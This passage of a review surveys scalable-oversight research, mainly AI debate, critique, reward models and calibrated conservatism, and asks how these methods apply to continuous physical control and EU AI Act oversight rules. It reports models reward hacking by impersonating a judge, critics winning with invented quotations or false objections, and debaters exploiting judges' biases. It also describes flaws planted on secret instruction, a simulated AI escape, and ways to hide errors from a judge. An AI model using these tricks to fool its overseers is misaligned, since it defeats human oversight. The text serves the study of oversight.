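The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes Bob has the computing power to find the factor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption. In its version of debate, the honest system needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the solution is. For example, an AI system could draft an entire legal contract while a person judged only a few sentences of it. The proofs also allow for some random variation in people's judgements.

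This method needs a solution whose steps a person could judge one by one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such a solution may be too long even for the AI system to write out, even when a shorter version exists that only an AI system can follow. The debaters then have to break the shorter version into parts as they go, which brings back the hidden-error problem.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. Suppose the rewards work like a fair bet, and Alice says that 90% is too low for one claim. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. She doesn't know where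 the factor is either, so on average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Under Bob's estimates, the expected number of false claims is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so he can show that the argument fails without finding the error.

The new rules make some true answers harder to defend. An honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in Bob's estimates, and she may not always have one.

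Other researchers study similar methods without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops them for a single AI system. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a human checker who makes mistakes, so more checking catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. In their example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule and rejects it as soon as one fails. If there are 20 requirements and one hidden conflict, the organiser has to check 19 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 19 only 83% of the time.

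### Critique, reward models and weak supervisors

In critique, an AI system lists the flaws in an answer to help a person judge it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics also invented some. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models wrote better critiques but produced answers that were harder to criticise. Critique therefore keeps working only if critics improve at least as fast as answers become harder to fault.

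Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds up supervision in stages. A reward model is a network that learns to predict people's ratings, so it can score far more answers than people could. People first train simple assistants with such a model, then use those assistants to help them rate a more capable system. If the system designs computer chips, one assistant might estimate how hot a chip will get while another looks for security flaws, and the person would weigh their reports. But if an assistant consistently misses one kind of fault, the next system learns from ratings that don't reflect that fault.

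In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. The stronger model may already have most of the knowledge it needs, in which case the labels mainly show it which task to do. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, it can learn the general pattern and outperform its supervisor. If the weaker model always makes the same mistake, that mistake is part of the pattern and the stronger model may learn it too, like the "human simulator" in the SmartVault example. This method may produce a better controller, but it does not help an operator judge its decisions.

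### Judges who could not read the story

Most tests compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In early experiments, judges answered questions about a story that the debaters had read. When judges had limited access to the story, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and held longer debates between people, who could quote from it and answer the judge's questions. Judges were more accurate with these debates than with a single adviser, who often obscured the relevant evidence. Debates between GPT-4 models did not bring the same benefit.

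Khan and colleagues had more success with language models in 2024. Debate helped both people and weaker models judge, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a further improvement from training a model to debate against copies of itself.

A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge information as well as an argument. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also tested debate on maths, coding, logic and picture questions, where the judges' main disadvantage was being weaker models than the debaters. On these questions, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

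The single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate. In many studies, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so judges unsurprisingly do better when they hear both sides. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) instead measures how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. If the judge gives the system's answer a probability of 0.8 when the system argues for the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the advantage of honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

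Researchers tested debate and other oversight methods on 100 school maths problems, using a judge weaker than the models advising it. Some of these models also had a calculator that the judge did not have. Debate rewarded honesty most. Consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, did worse than ignoring the advice, apparently because the exchange with the judge gave the adviser more chances to mislead. The models lied only when the researchers told them to, so the test depends on how well they can imitate a dishonest system.

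### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution to a judge. The judge was a weaker model, but it could see the whole problem and the solution. In debate, a critic that was free to agree or disagree also gave its view. The score averaged how well the judge recognised right solutions and how well it recognised wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

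| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Points gained over a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

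In the three successful pairs, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic had made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which matters most in the argument about overrides.

In these pairs, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to read. Rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but engineers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

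### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again. The judges' only disadvantage was knowing less than the debaters, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table also includes some of the models Carro and colleagues tested as judges.

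| Judge | Arguments from | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved with debate, but it started below chance. The percentages imply that about 92 people were in that group, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Across the groups that read debates, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but only about a quarter were that confident.

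Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate could be due to chance, but the decline for Gemma, a much smaller model, was statistically significant. This is a problem for plans to have weaker models do most of the judging.

A debater can also win by exploiting people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 judgements favoured the debater who did this. Judges who mentioned a bias sided with that debater 8 times out of 13, about as often as the rest, so noticing a bias did not seem to help. Judges who looked for inconsistencies sided with that debater only 2 times out of 8, but that is too few cases to show that the method works.

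Weak judges may do better if their advisers cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with two stronger groups of judges.

### Training against a judge

A system that trains against a fixed judge can learn which mistakes the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A smaller model, which did not change during training, judged each solution eight times. For example, if the judge approved a solution six times, the solver received a reward of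 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, since people who don't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

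Debate created a new way to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and letting the solver reply offset part of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without restrictions like these will normally end with the systems exploiting the judge. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with false objections.

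These results support the claim that training can concentrate mistakes where a reviewer will miss them. They also show that a critic can slow this down, at least in maths.

### Oversight as the gap widens

Engels estimated how often a weaker AI system would successfully supervise one rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers:

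| Game | What the weaker side has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping a company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games comes largely from its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

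The percentages are also not forecasts of how often people will control advanced AI. Engels fitted lines to the results of games between existing models, then calculated how often supervision in stages would succeed, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 70% chance each would both succeed only 49% of the time. The calculation treats the stages as independent, although a mistake in one could easily affect the next. The "dangerous" models were only playing a role, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the escape had succeeded.

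How results changed with ability may be more informative than the percentages. On one set of debate questions, better models were better judges, while better debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, judges hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, better attackers won more often, mainly because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the harmful function better.

### What the tests have in common

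Researchers have also tried debate on treatment decisions for patients, but nearly all the tests share four features:

- The debaters and the judge deal with a question in text, such as a maths problem or a claim about a story.
- The researchers know the right answer, so they can count the judge's mistakes.
- The judge has no urgent deadline, and nothing gets worse while the debaters argue.
- No physical process is involved, so a wrong verdict damages no equipment and does not change the situation in which the judge makes the next decision.

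## Adapting debate and related methods to continuous physical control

Suppose a cooling controller proposes lowering the condenser water temperature from 24°C to 21°C, and two AI systems debate the change in front of an operator. Alice argues for 21°C and Bob for the usual 24°C. The operator's task is harder than judging a maths solution, because the plant keeps running during the debate and nobody has a correct answer to check the arguments against.

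### Why a plant is harder to debate than a text

The settings are real numbers, so there is no short list of possible answers. Alice could propose 21.0°C, 21.1°C or 20.95°C, and a debate between the first two would waste the operator's time. Comparing each proposal with the usual setting gives the debate two clear sides. It also means Alice only has to show that her setting is better than the usual one, not that it is the best of all.

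Deadlines are a more serious obstacle. A 600-word debate takes about three minutes to read. An operator who read one for each of BCOOLER's 288 daily decisions would spend more than 14 hours a day reading. In a power grid emergency, reading a single debate could take three of the eight minutes available.

The debaters may also disagree honestly, because neither knows what the weather or the occupants will do. If Alice predicts a saving and a storm prevents it, she was wrong but not dishonest. One day's result is therefore weak evidence about which debater to trust.

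An action's value often depends on what the controller does next. Turning down a chiller may be sensible if the fans speed up ten minutes later and harmful if they don't. Alice therefore has to defend a whole plan, or the policy that will make the later decisions.

Finally, the evidence consists of measurements and simulations, which are harder to verify than quotations from a story. A judge can confirm that the story contains a quoted sentence, but a quoted temperature may match the sensor's log and still be wrong, and a simulation may leave out a pump that affects the outcome.

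### What people can debate in time

These obstacles rule out live debate for most routine control decisions, but people can debate the policy that makes those decisions before it runs the plant. They can also debate individual plans when there are hours for discussion.

| Decision | Live debate | What people can debate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fast control loops | No | The design and its limits |
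| Cooling setpoints every five minutes | At most an occasional one | The policy, its reward and its constraints |
| Switching in a grid emergency | One narrow question, if there is time | A list of plans for likely failures |
| Tomorrow's generating schedule | Yes | The rules for making schedules |
| A new constraint or a retrained policy | Yes, before it takes effect | Not needed |

In a debate about a policy, Bob tries to find a situation where it does badly. He might show that the policy starts an engine 60 times on a mild day, or that it leaves no spare chiller in a heat wave. The operator can judge that one situation without studying thousands of ordinary decisions. If Bob finds nothing, the policy may be good, or Bob may not have searched well enough.

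Emergency plans can work in a similar way. Engineers could debate a switching plan for the loss of a particular line months before the line fails. During the emergency, the operator would only have to check that the grid resembles the case the engineers debated. This would not help with a failure nobody had prepared for.

Debating policies beforehand is also difficult if the policies keep changing. With daily retraining like BCOOLER's, a debate about Monday's version might not apply to Tuesday's. Engineers could retrain less often, or require another debate when a new version differs from the old one by more than a set limit.

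### Debate as part of the reward

The closest tested method uses debate during training, when there is no deadline. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) trained a policy to choose treatments for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Like a physical system under control, a patient changes over time, and each treatment affects the choices that follow.

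The study used hospital records of 18,585 patients. Every four hours, the policy received 44 facts about a patient, such as heart rate, temperature and age. It then chose one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, for 25 possible actions. Dividing each treatment's doses into five levels avoided the problem of real-valued actions.

The environment reward was +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died, with smaller adjustments along the way for signs of organ failure. A baseline policy learned from this reward alone. A second policy also learned from debates, which worked as follows:

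1. The second policy and the baseline policy each choose a treatment for the same patient.
2. Two debating agents take turns revealing facts about the patient, one in support of each treatment. Each reveals three.
3. A judge sees only those six facts, about 14% of the total, and scores how well they justify each treatment.
4. The debate reward is +5 if the judge scores the second policy's treatment higher, −5 if it scores the baseline's higher, and 0 if the scores are equal.
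5. The second policy learns from the combined reward (1 − λ) × environment reward + λ × debate reward, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

The judge was a neural network trained on pairs of treatments, one chosen by the patient's clinician and the other a random alternative. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's choice, so they counted it as the right answer.

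Another test measured how well the judge recognised the clinician's choice when given different kinds of evidence. The last column shows the results when an opposing agent tried to persuade the judge to prefer the alternative.

| Source of the evidence | No opponent | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Six random facts | 65% | Not tested |
| Six facts ranked highest by SHAP, a standard explanation method | About 70% | Not tested |
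| An agent trained alone | Nearly 90% | 38% |
| Agents trained through debate | Nearly 90% | About 85% |

The figures of nearly 90% overstate how much the evidence would help a real judge, because the agents were arguing for the answer that counted as right. The last column is a better test. The agents trained through debate chose facts that an opponent found hard to undermine, while the agent trained alone chose facts that sounded convincing only until someone answered them. An operator has reason to want evidence that is hard to undermine, since a controller's explanation normally faces no opponent.

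The second policy chose the same treatment as the baseline about 49% of the time when λ was 0.25 and about 35% when λ was 1. When the treatments differed, the judge favoured the second policy more often as λ rose. Sukovic and Radanovic report that adding debate hardly reduced performance, but they describe a trade-off between performance and how well the policy could justify its decisions, and they advise designers to choose λ carefully.

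That choice can determine whether the policy learns to take an unusual cooling action. Suppose the action would earn an environment reward 2 points higher than the baseline action, but the judge rates the baseline as better justified. Ignoring later rewards, the unusual action gains 2 × (1 − λ) points and loses 5λ. With λ at 0.25, it is ahead by 0.25 points. With λ at 0.5, it is behind by 1.5 points, so the policy learns to avoid it. This protects the plant if the judge's preference reflects a real danger, but loses the saving if it reflects only that the action is unfamiliar.

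The judge in the sepsis study preferred what clinicians already did, so the debate reward worked largely as a penalty for departing from established practice. Such a penalty may be useful in a hospital, but it cannot show whether debate helps people recognise decisions better than their own. The judge's preference may also explain why the policy trained only on debate, with λ at 1, remained competitive. About 94% of the patients in the records survived, so a policy that moved towards their clinicians' choices would probably appear to perform well.

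In these experiments, Sukovic and Radanovic estimated performance from past records, using a form of the importance sampling that engineers use for untried controllers. No clinician judged a debate, and no patient received a treatment that the policy chose. The debaters could cite only a patient's present condition, not what would happen after each treatment, which an operator usually needs to know as well.

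### A debate over predictions

Debaters could argue about consequences by comparing rollouts, which are step-by-step predictions of what the plant will do. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) studies a similar problem, in which a weak computer delegates a calculation to several powerful ones. The weak computer can always find the right answer if at least one of the powerful ones is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length of the calculation. The paper reports that its prototype for Windows programs was practical on commercial cloud servers.

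To illustrate how the same idea might work for a cooling plant, suppose Alice claims that a policy will keep the chilled water below 45°F all day, and Bob claims that the water will reach 46°F by late afternoon.

1. Alice and Bob start from the same plant state, policy and weather forecast. Each commits to a prediction for all 288 five-minute steps, so neither can change it later.
2. The judge compares their predictions for the middle of the day. If these agree, the dispute must begin in the second half. If they differ, it begins in the first half.
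3. The judge halves the disputed period again, and continues until one step remains. This takes at most nine rounds, because 2⁹ is 512, which is more than 288.
4. The debaters now agree on the state of the plant at one moment and disagree about it five minutes later. The judge checks that step.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the water will be at 44.0°F at 3:35 p.m., but Alice predicts 44.0°F at 3:40 and Bob predicts 44.3°F. The buildings add heat at a rate of 600 tons, and the chillers can remove only 570. A surplus of 30 tons for five minutes is 30,000 British thermal units (Btu). One Btu warms a pound of water by 1°F, so if the loop holds 100,000 pounds of well-mixed water, the water warms by 0.3°F. Bob is right about this step, and an engineer can confirm it without understanding why the policy chose its settings.

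The judge has found the first important error in Alice's prediction but has not checked all of Bob's, which could still be wrong at a later step. If Alice accepts the correction and still thinks the water will stay below 45°F, she and Bob can debate what will happen during the rest of the day.

Debate reduces the number of steps the judge must check from 288 to one. This is useful when each step is slow or expensive to check, for example because it requires an engineer's judgement, a detailed simulation of water flow, or an experiment. A judge who trusted an ordinary simulator would not need the debate, because the computer could run all 288 steps in less time.

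Weather also complicates the debate, because both debaters have to predict the same day. The judge could give them an agreed range of weather and let Bob choose the conditions in which he expects the policy to fail. One valid failure would disprove Alice's claim that the policy is safe throughout the range. If Alice wins, she has shown only that the policy is safe in the conditions Bob chose.

### Errors too small for the judge to reject

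Two computers that run the same calculation correctly may still get different results, because rounding can make the result depend on the order of the steps. To settle disputes about machine-learning calculations, *Verde* (2025) makes the operations reproducible. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts differences within a measured tolerance and narrows a larger disagreement to a single operation. A prediction about a real plant needs a much wider tolerance than these calculations do, because nobody knows exactly how the plant behaves.

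A dishonest debater can exploit the tolerance. Suppose the judge accepts any step whose error is at most 0.05°F, and Alice makes every step 0.05°F too cool. The judge will reject no step, but the prediction for the whole day may be badly wrong. This resembles an obfuscated argument, except that the error is spread over every step instead of hidden in one.

The total depends on what the plant does with a small disturbance. Let e be the error allowed at each step, and let L be the factor by which a temperature difference grows or shrinks from one step to the next. If L is 0.9, a difference of 1°F becomes 0.9°F after five minutes. Over n steps, the hidden error can reach

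e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

The last step contributes e, the one before it contributes eL, and so on back to the first. With e at 0.05°F, the largest possible hidden errors are:

| L | After one hour (12 steps) | After one day (288 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36°F | 0.50°F |
| 0.99 | 0.57°F | 4.7°F |
| 1 | 0.60°F | 14.4°F |
| 1.01 | 0.63°F | 83°F |

The same mathematics applies to honest errors in learned models, although a dishonest debater would try to reach the worst case. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error of a long prediction using the one-step error and a constant like L. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rough growth rate as eLⁿ/(L − 1), which fits the last row of the table. It also warns that a controller that plans further ahead in a flawed model may exploit the flaws more.

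The judge can allow for hidden error by requiring a margin. If L is 0.9 and the limit is 45°F, the judge can accept a prediction that never rises above 44.5°F. If L is 1, the predicted water temperature would have to stay below 30.6°F, which is under the freezing point. The method therefore suits plants that correct themselves strongly, such as one whose lower-level controller quickly brings the temperature back to its setpoint. Engineers who already have a certificate showing that disturbances shrink can use it to calculate L.

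It suits other processes less well. A well-insulated storage tank keeps most of an extra degree of heat for hours, so its L is close to 1. Wear is permanent, so every small underestimate of it stays in the total. A disturbance on a power grid may even grow after a line fails. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes restricting a learned model's constant as one way to keep long predictions from drifting, but this changes only the model, so the real tank's L remains close to 1.

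Shorter debates are a partial remedy. If Alice and Bob predict only the next hour and then start again from new measurements, the hidden error is at most 0.6°F even when L is 1. However, the judge has to hold 24 debates a day instead of one, and none of them would cover a harm that takes a week to develop.

### When the debaters agree on every reading

Restarting from new measurements works only if the measurements are accurate. In the DeepMind–Trane trials, a chiller's sensor read 47°F while the master sensor read 45°F for nearly the same water. Suppose Alice defends BCOOLER's setting by claiming that the chiller's sensor reads 2°F too high, and Bob claims that the master sensor reads 2°F too low, so the water is over the limit.

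The halving procedure can't settle this dispute. Both debaters predict readings of 47°F and 45°F at every step, so they never disagree about anything in the log. If Bob points out that the gap was only half a degree in the spring, he shows that at least one sensor has drifted but not which one, so Alice can accept the whole history and keep her explanation.

A useful rule would require the debaters to name a measurement for which they predict different results. Here, that could be a recently calibrated thermometer in the supply pipe:

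| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Chiller | Master |
| Chiller and master readings | 47°F and 45°F | 47°F and 45°F |
| Reading of a third thermometer | 45°F | 47°F |
| Is the water within its limit? | Yes | No |

The debate then ends with a request to a technician rather than a verdict. Suppose the third thermometer reads 46.8°F and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. That reading is about 600 times more likely if Bob is right than if Alice is. With a standard deviation of 2°F, it would be only about 1.5 times more likely, which is weak evidence for Bob. The thermometer can settle the disagreement only if its error is small compared with the gap between the two predictions.

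A reading near 46°F would fit neither debater's explanation well. Both sensors might be off by one degree, which neither debater proposed. The judge must therefore be free to reject both explanations, even though debate normally produces a winner.

Bob could also abuse the rule by repeatedly requesting time-consuming measurements. The judge could limit the number of requests each debater can make, as the grid competition limited alarms. The technician would then spend time on the measurements the debaters considered most important, but a debater who had used up its requests might be unable to expose a later fault.

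### Choosing between two models with one measurement

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) proves a related result for a learner who wants to know which of two predictive models is more accurate but can check very few of their predictions. In one example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction means making the proteins and examining them with an electron microscope. A plant owner choosing between two simulators would be in a similar position.

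In the simplest version, the learner draws some random test cases and asks two competing advisers, called provers, for the models' predictions and the true result in each case. If the provers agree on everything, the learner uses their answers. If they disagree about a value, the learner checks that value and from then on trusts the prover who was right. The learner therefore makes at most one check, whereas estimating a model's error to within one percentage point without help takes on the order of 10,000.

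Canetti and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two very accurate models. Suppose one simulator is wrong in 10 cases out of a million and the other in 20. Random tests would rarely find any of these cases. With competing provers, the learner can still pick a model whose error is close to that of the better one, again by checking the truth only once. With only one prover, the learner would have to check almost every case.

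The guarantee requires at least one prover to be honest and to know the true results. In the simple version, the provers still have to obtain those results, so the method saves experiments only for the learner. In the stronger version, the computation the provers need may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Engineers cannot always create the conditions in a plant needed to check a disputed prediction, such as the hottest afternoon in 20 years. Measurements are also noisy, and one misleading reading could make the learner trust the wrong prover for the rest of the procedure, so engineers would probably have to repeat the decisive measurement several times.

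### What to do while the question is open

The cooling plant still needs a setpoint while the technician fetches the thermometer. Setting the chiller to 45°F uses some extra electricity but keeps the water within its limit whichever debater is right. A controller with a safe fallback like this can use it whenever its overseers are worried.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to decide how much worry is enough. An agent gives each possible action a a score U(a) for how useful it is. Several weaker overseers also score each action, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from the ones they give a safe baseline action. If this total is Δ(a), the agent takes the action with the highest value of

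U(a) − c × Δ(a),

where c is a number that sets how conservative the agent must be. After each action, c changes by η × (loss − α). The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose an unusual setting is 3 points more useful than the baseline, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by a total of 2. The agent uses the unusual setting as long as c is below 1.5. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, each harmful action raises c by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which keeps the share of harmful actions near 5%.

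Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and for about half the problems it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The overseers' scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The least thorough solution was the baseline.

| Method | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
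|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its target for harm but lost most of the stronger solutions' advantage. It lost less in a text-based adventure game. With a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

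The guarantee holds even if conditions change in the worst possible way, which is valuable in a plant. But the method requires feedback on whether each action did harm. If that feedback arrives D decisions late, the limit on the average rate of harm after n decisions rises by D/n. For a controller that acts every five minutes, a delay of one day adds about 3 percentage points over the first month. A delay of one year leaves no useful limit for the first year, so the method offers little protection against harm that appears slowly, such as wear.

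It also depends on the overseers noticing a difference between a harmful action and the baseline. If their scores for the two differ by a total of only 0.01, c would have to reach 300 before the agent avoided the action. That would take more than 1,000 harmful actions, and by then the agent would also have given up nearly every other departure from the baseline. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so an action that the overseers consider safer than the baseline gets the same penalty as one they consider more dangerous by the same amount.

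A 5% target would allow about 14 harmful decisions a day in a plant like BCOOLER's. That could be acceptable if each only wasted a little electricity, but not if one could burst a pipe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for them.

### Asking a person for help

A controller that has no good fallback could ask a person instead. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which an AI agent and a person choose at the same time. The agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

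Both players receive the same reward, which falls sharply after an unsafe action and slightly each time the agent asks or the person oversees. In a small simulated world, an unsafe action lowered the reward by 50 points, and asking and overseeing lowered it by 0.1 each. Apart from later effects, getting help was worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeded 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

The agent in that world had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated person could recognise a step into lava but did not know the way to the goal. It corrected the agent by choosing a safe step at random. After training, the agent asked for help near the lava, avoided it completely and still reached the goal. The managers at the BCOOLER sites could likewise recognise a broken constraint.

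A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant might, for example, let the wrong guest into a house. The agent learned to ask 99.4% of the time at risky moments and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. The overseer learned to oversee 99.8% of the time at risky moments and 2.7% at safe ones. But the overseer was another language model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how reliably a tired person would respond.

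Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent does better by acting instead of asking, the person does no worse. This follows directly when both have the same reward, because anything that raises the agent's expected reward also raises the person's. The hard part is writing a reward that includes everything the person cares about. If the reward leaves out wear on a bearing, for example, the agent has no reason to ask before causing that wear.

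The agent also has to recognise when it needs help, as the agents in RTE's competition did when they raised their own alarms. In the experiments, it learned this from training that included the lava and the risky requests, so it might still act confidently in a kind of danger that its training did not cover. Bob, as the debating opponent, could help by objecting to actions that the controller had not flagged.

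### The nearest tests to a working plant

Language models have debated designs for simulated robots. In *DEBATE2CREATE* (2026), one model proposes changes to a robot's body, such as longer legs. A second model criticises the changes and writes a reward for training the robot to move. The first model revises its design in response. A physics simulator then trains the robot and measures how far it travels.

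Over five rounds, the method trained 80 combinations of body and reward for each of five simulated robots. The best designs scored 18% to 35% higher than the best of 80 produced without repeated feedback. Under some of the training rewards, robots earned points by rocking back and forth. The second model identified this flaw during the debate and added a penalty for moving backwards.

This is a useful example of a critic finding a gap in a reward, but it tests design rather than oversight. The simulator's score determined the winner, and the AI judges only gave feedback. No weaker judge had to decide whether a design was safe, and a robot that fell over in the simulator did no damage. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of debate from that of several rounds of simulation results, so the criticism may account for only part of the improvement.

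*DEBATE2CREATE*, the sepsis study, and the experiments with stories, maths and code did not test whether debate helps an operator supervise a real or simulated plant. The case for using debate in a control room therefore rests on theory and on results from quite different tasks.

RTE's simulated grid would be a practical place to start. Researchers could show experienced operators a set of switching plans, some of which cause an overload several hours later, and give them eight minutes to judge each one. Some operators would hear from two debaters, some from a single adviser, and some would have only a simulator. Operators already test plans with a simulator, so debate would have to help them catch more bad plans than the simulator does alone. The researchers should also omit something from the simulator's model, such as a power station, and see whether a debater leads the operator to check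 for the omission.

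## What laws, standards and operators require of human oversight

Nobody has yet measured how well plant operators catch a superhuman controller's harmful decisions. Laws and official guidance nevertheless rely on people to oversee AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act sets out what an overseer must be able to do. Engineering standards rely more on separate protection equipment, which works even if nobody notices the problem.

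### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes such components as ones whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure.

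An office building's cooling controller is probably outside this category. A controller that switches transmission lines is harder to classify. Its mistakes could cause a blackout, but the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure without being needed to run it, such as water-pressure monitors.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to do what this table lists, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies each item to a controller whose actions nobody can judge one by one.

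| What the overseer must be able to do | With a controller they cannot judge |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | They can notice a plant in a bad state, but may mistake a clever action for an anomaly |
| Remember that people tend to rely too much on automation | They can, but this does not tell them which action is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | They can read a setpoint, but may not know its purpose |
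| Disregard, override or reverse the output | They can, but have little basis for deciding when |
| Stop the system safely | They can, if the plant has a working fallback |

The EU AI Act permits fully automated operation, without a person approving every action. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the overseer need not know whether a switching plan is the cheapest. A plant owner could argue that a controller complies because a safety filter blocks dangerous actions, alarms report bad conditions, and a stop button hands control to simpler rules. Sharma and Pursiainen say the measures the Act may require include built-in limits that the system cannot override.

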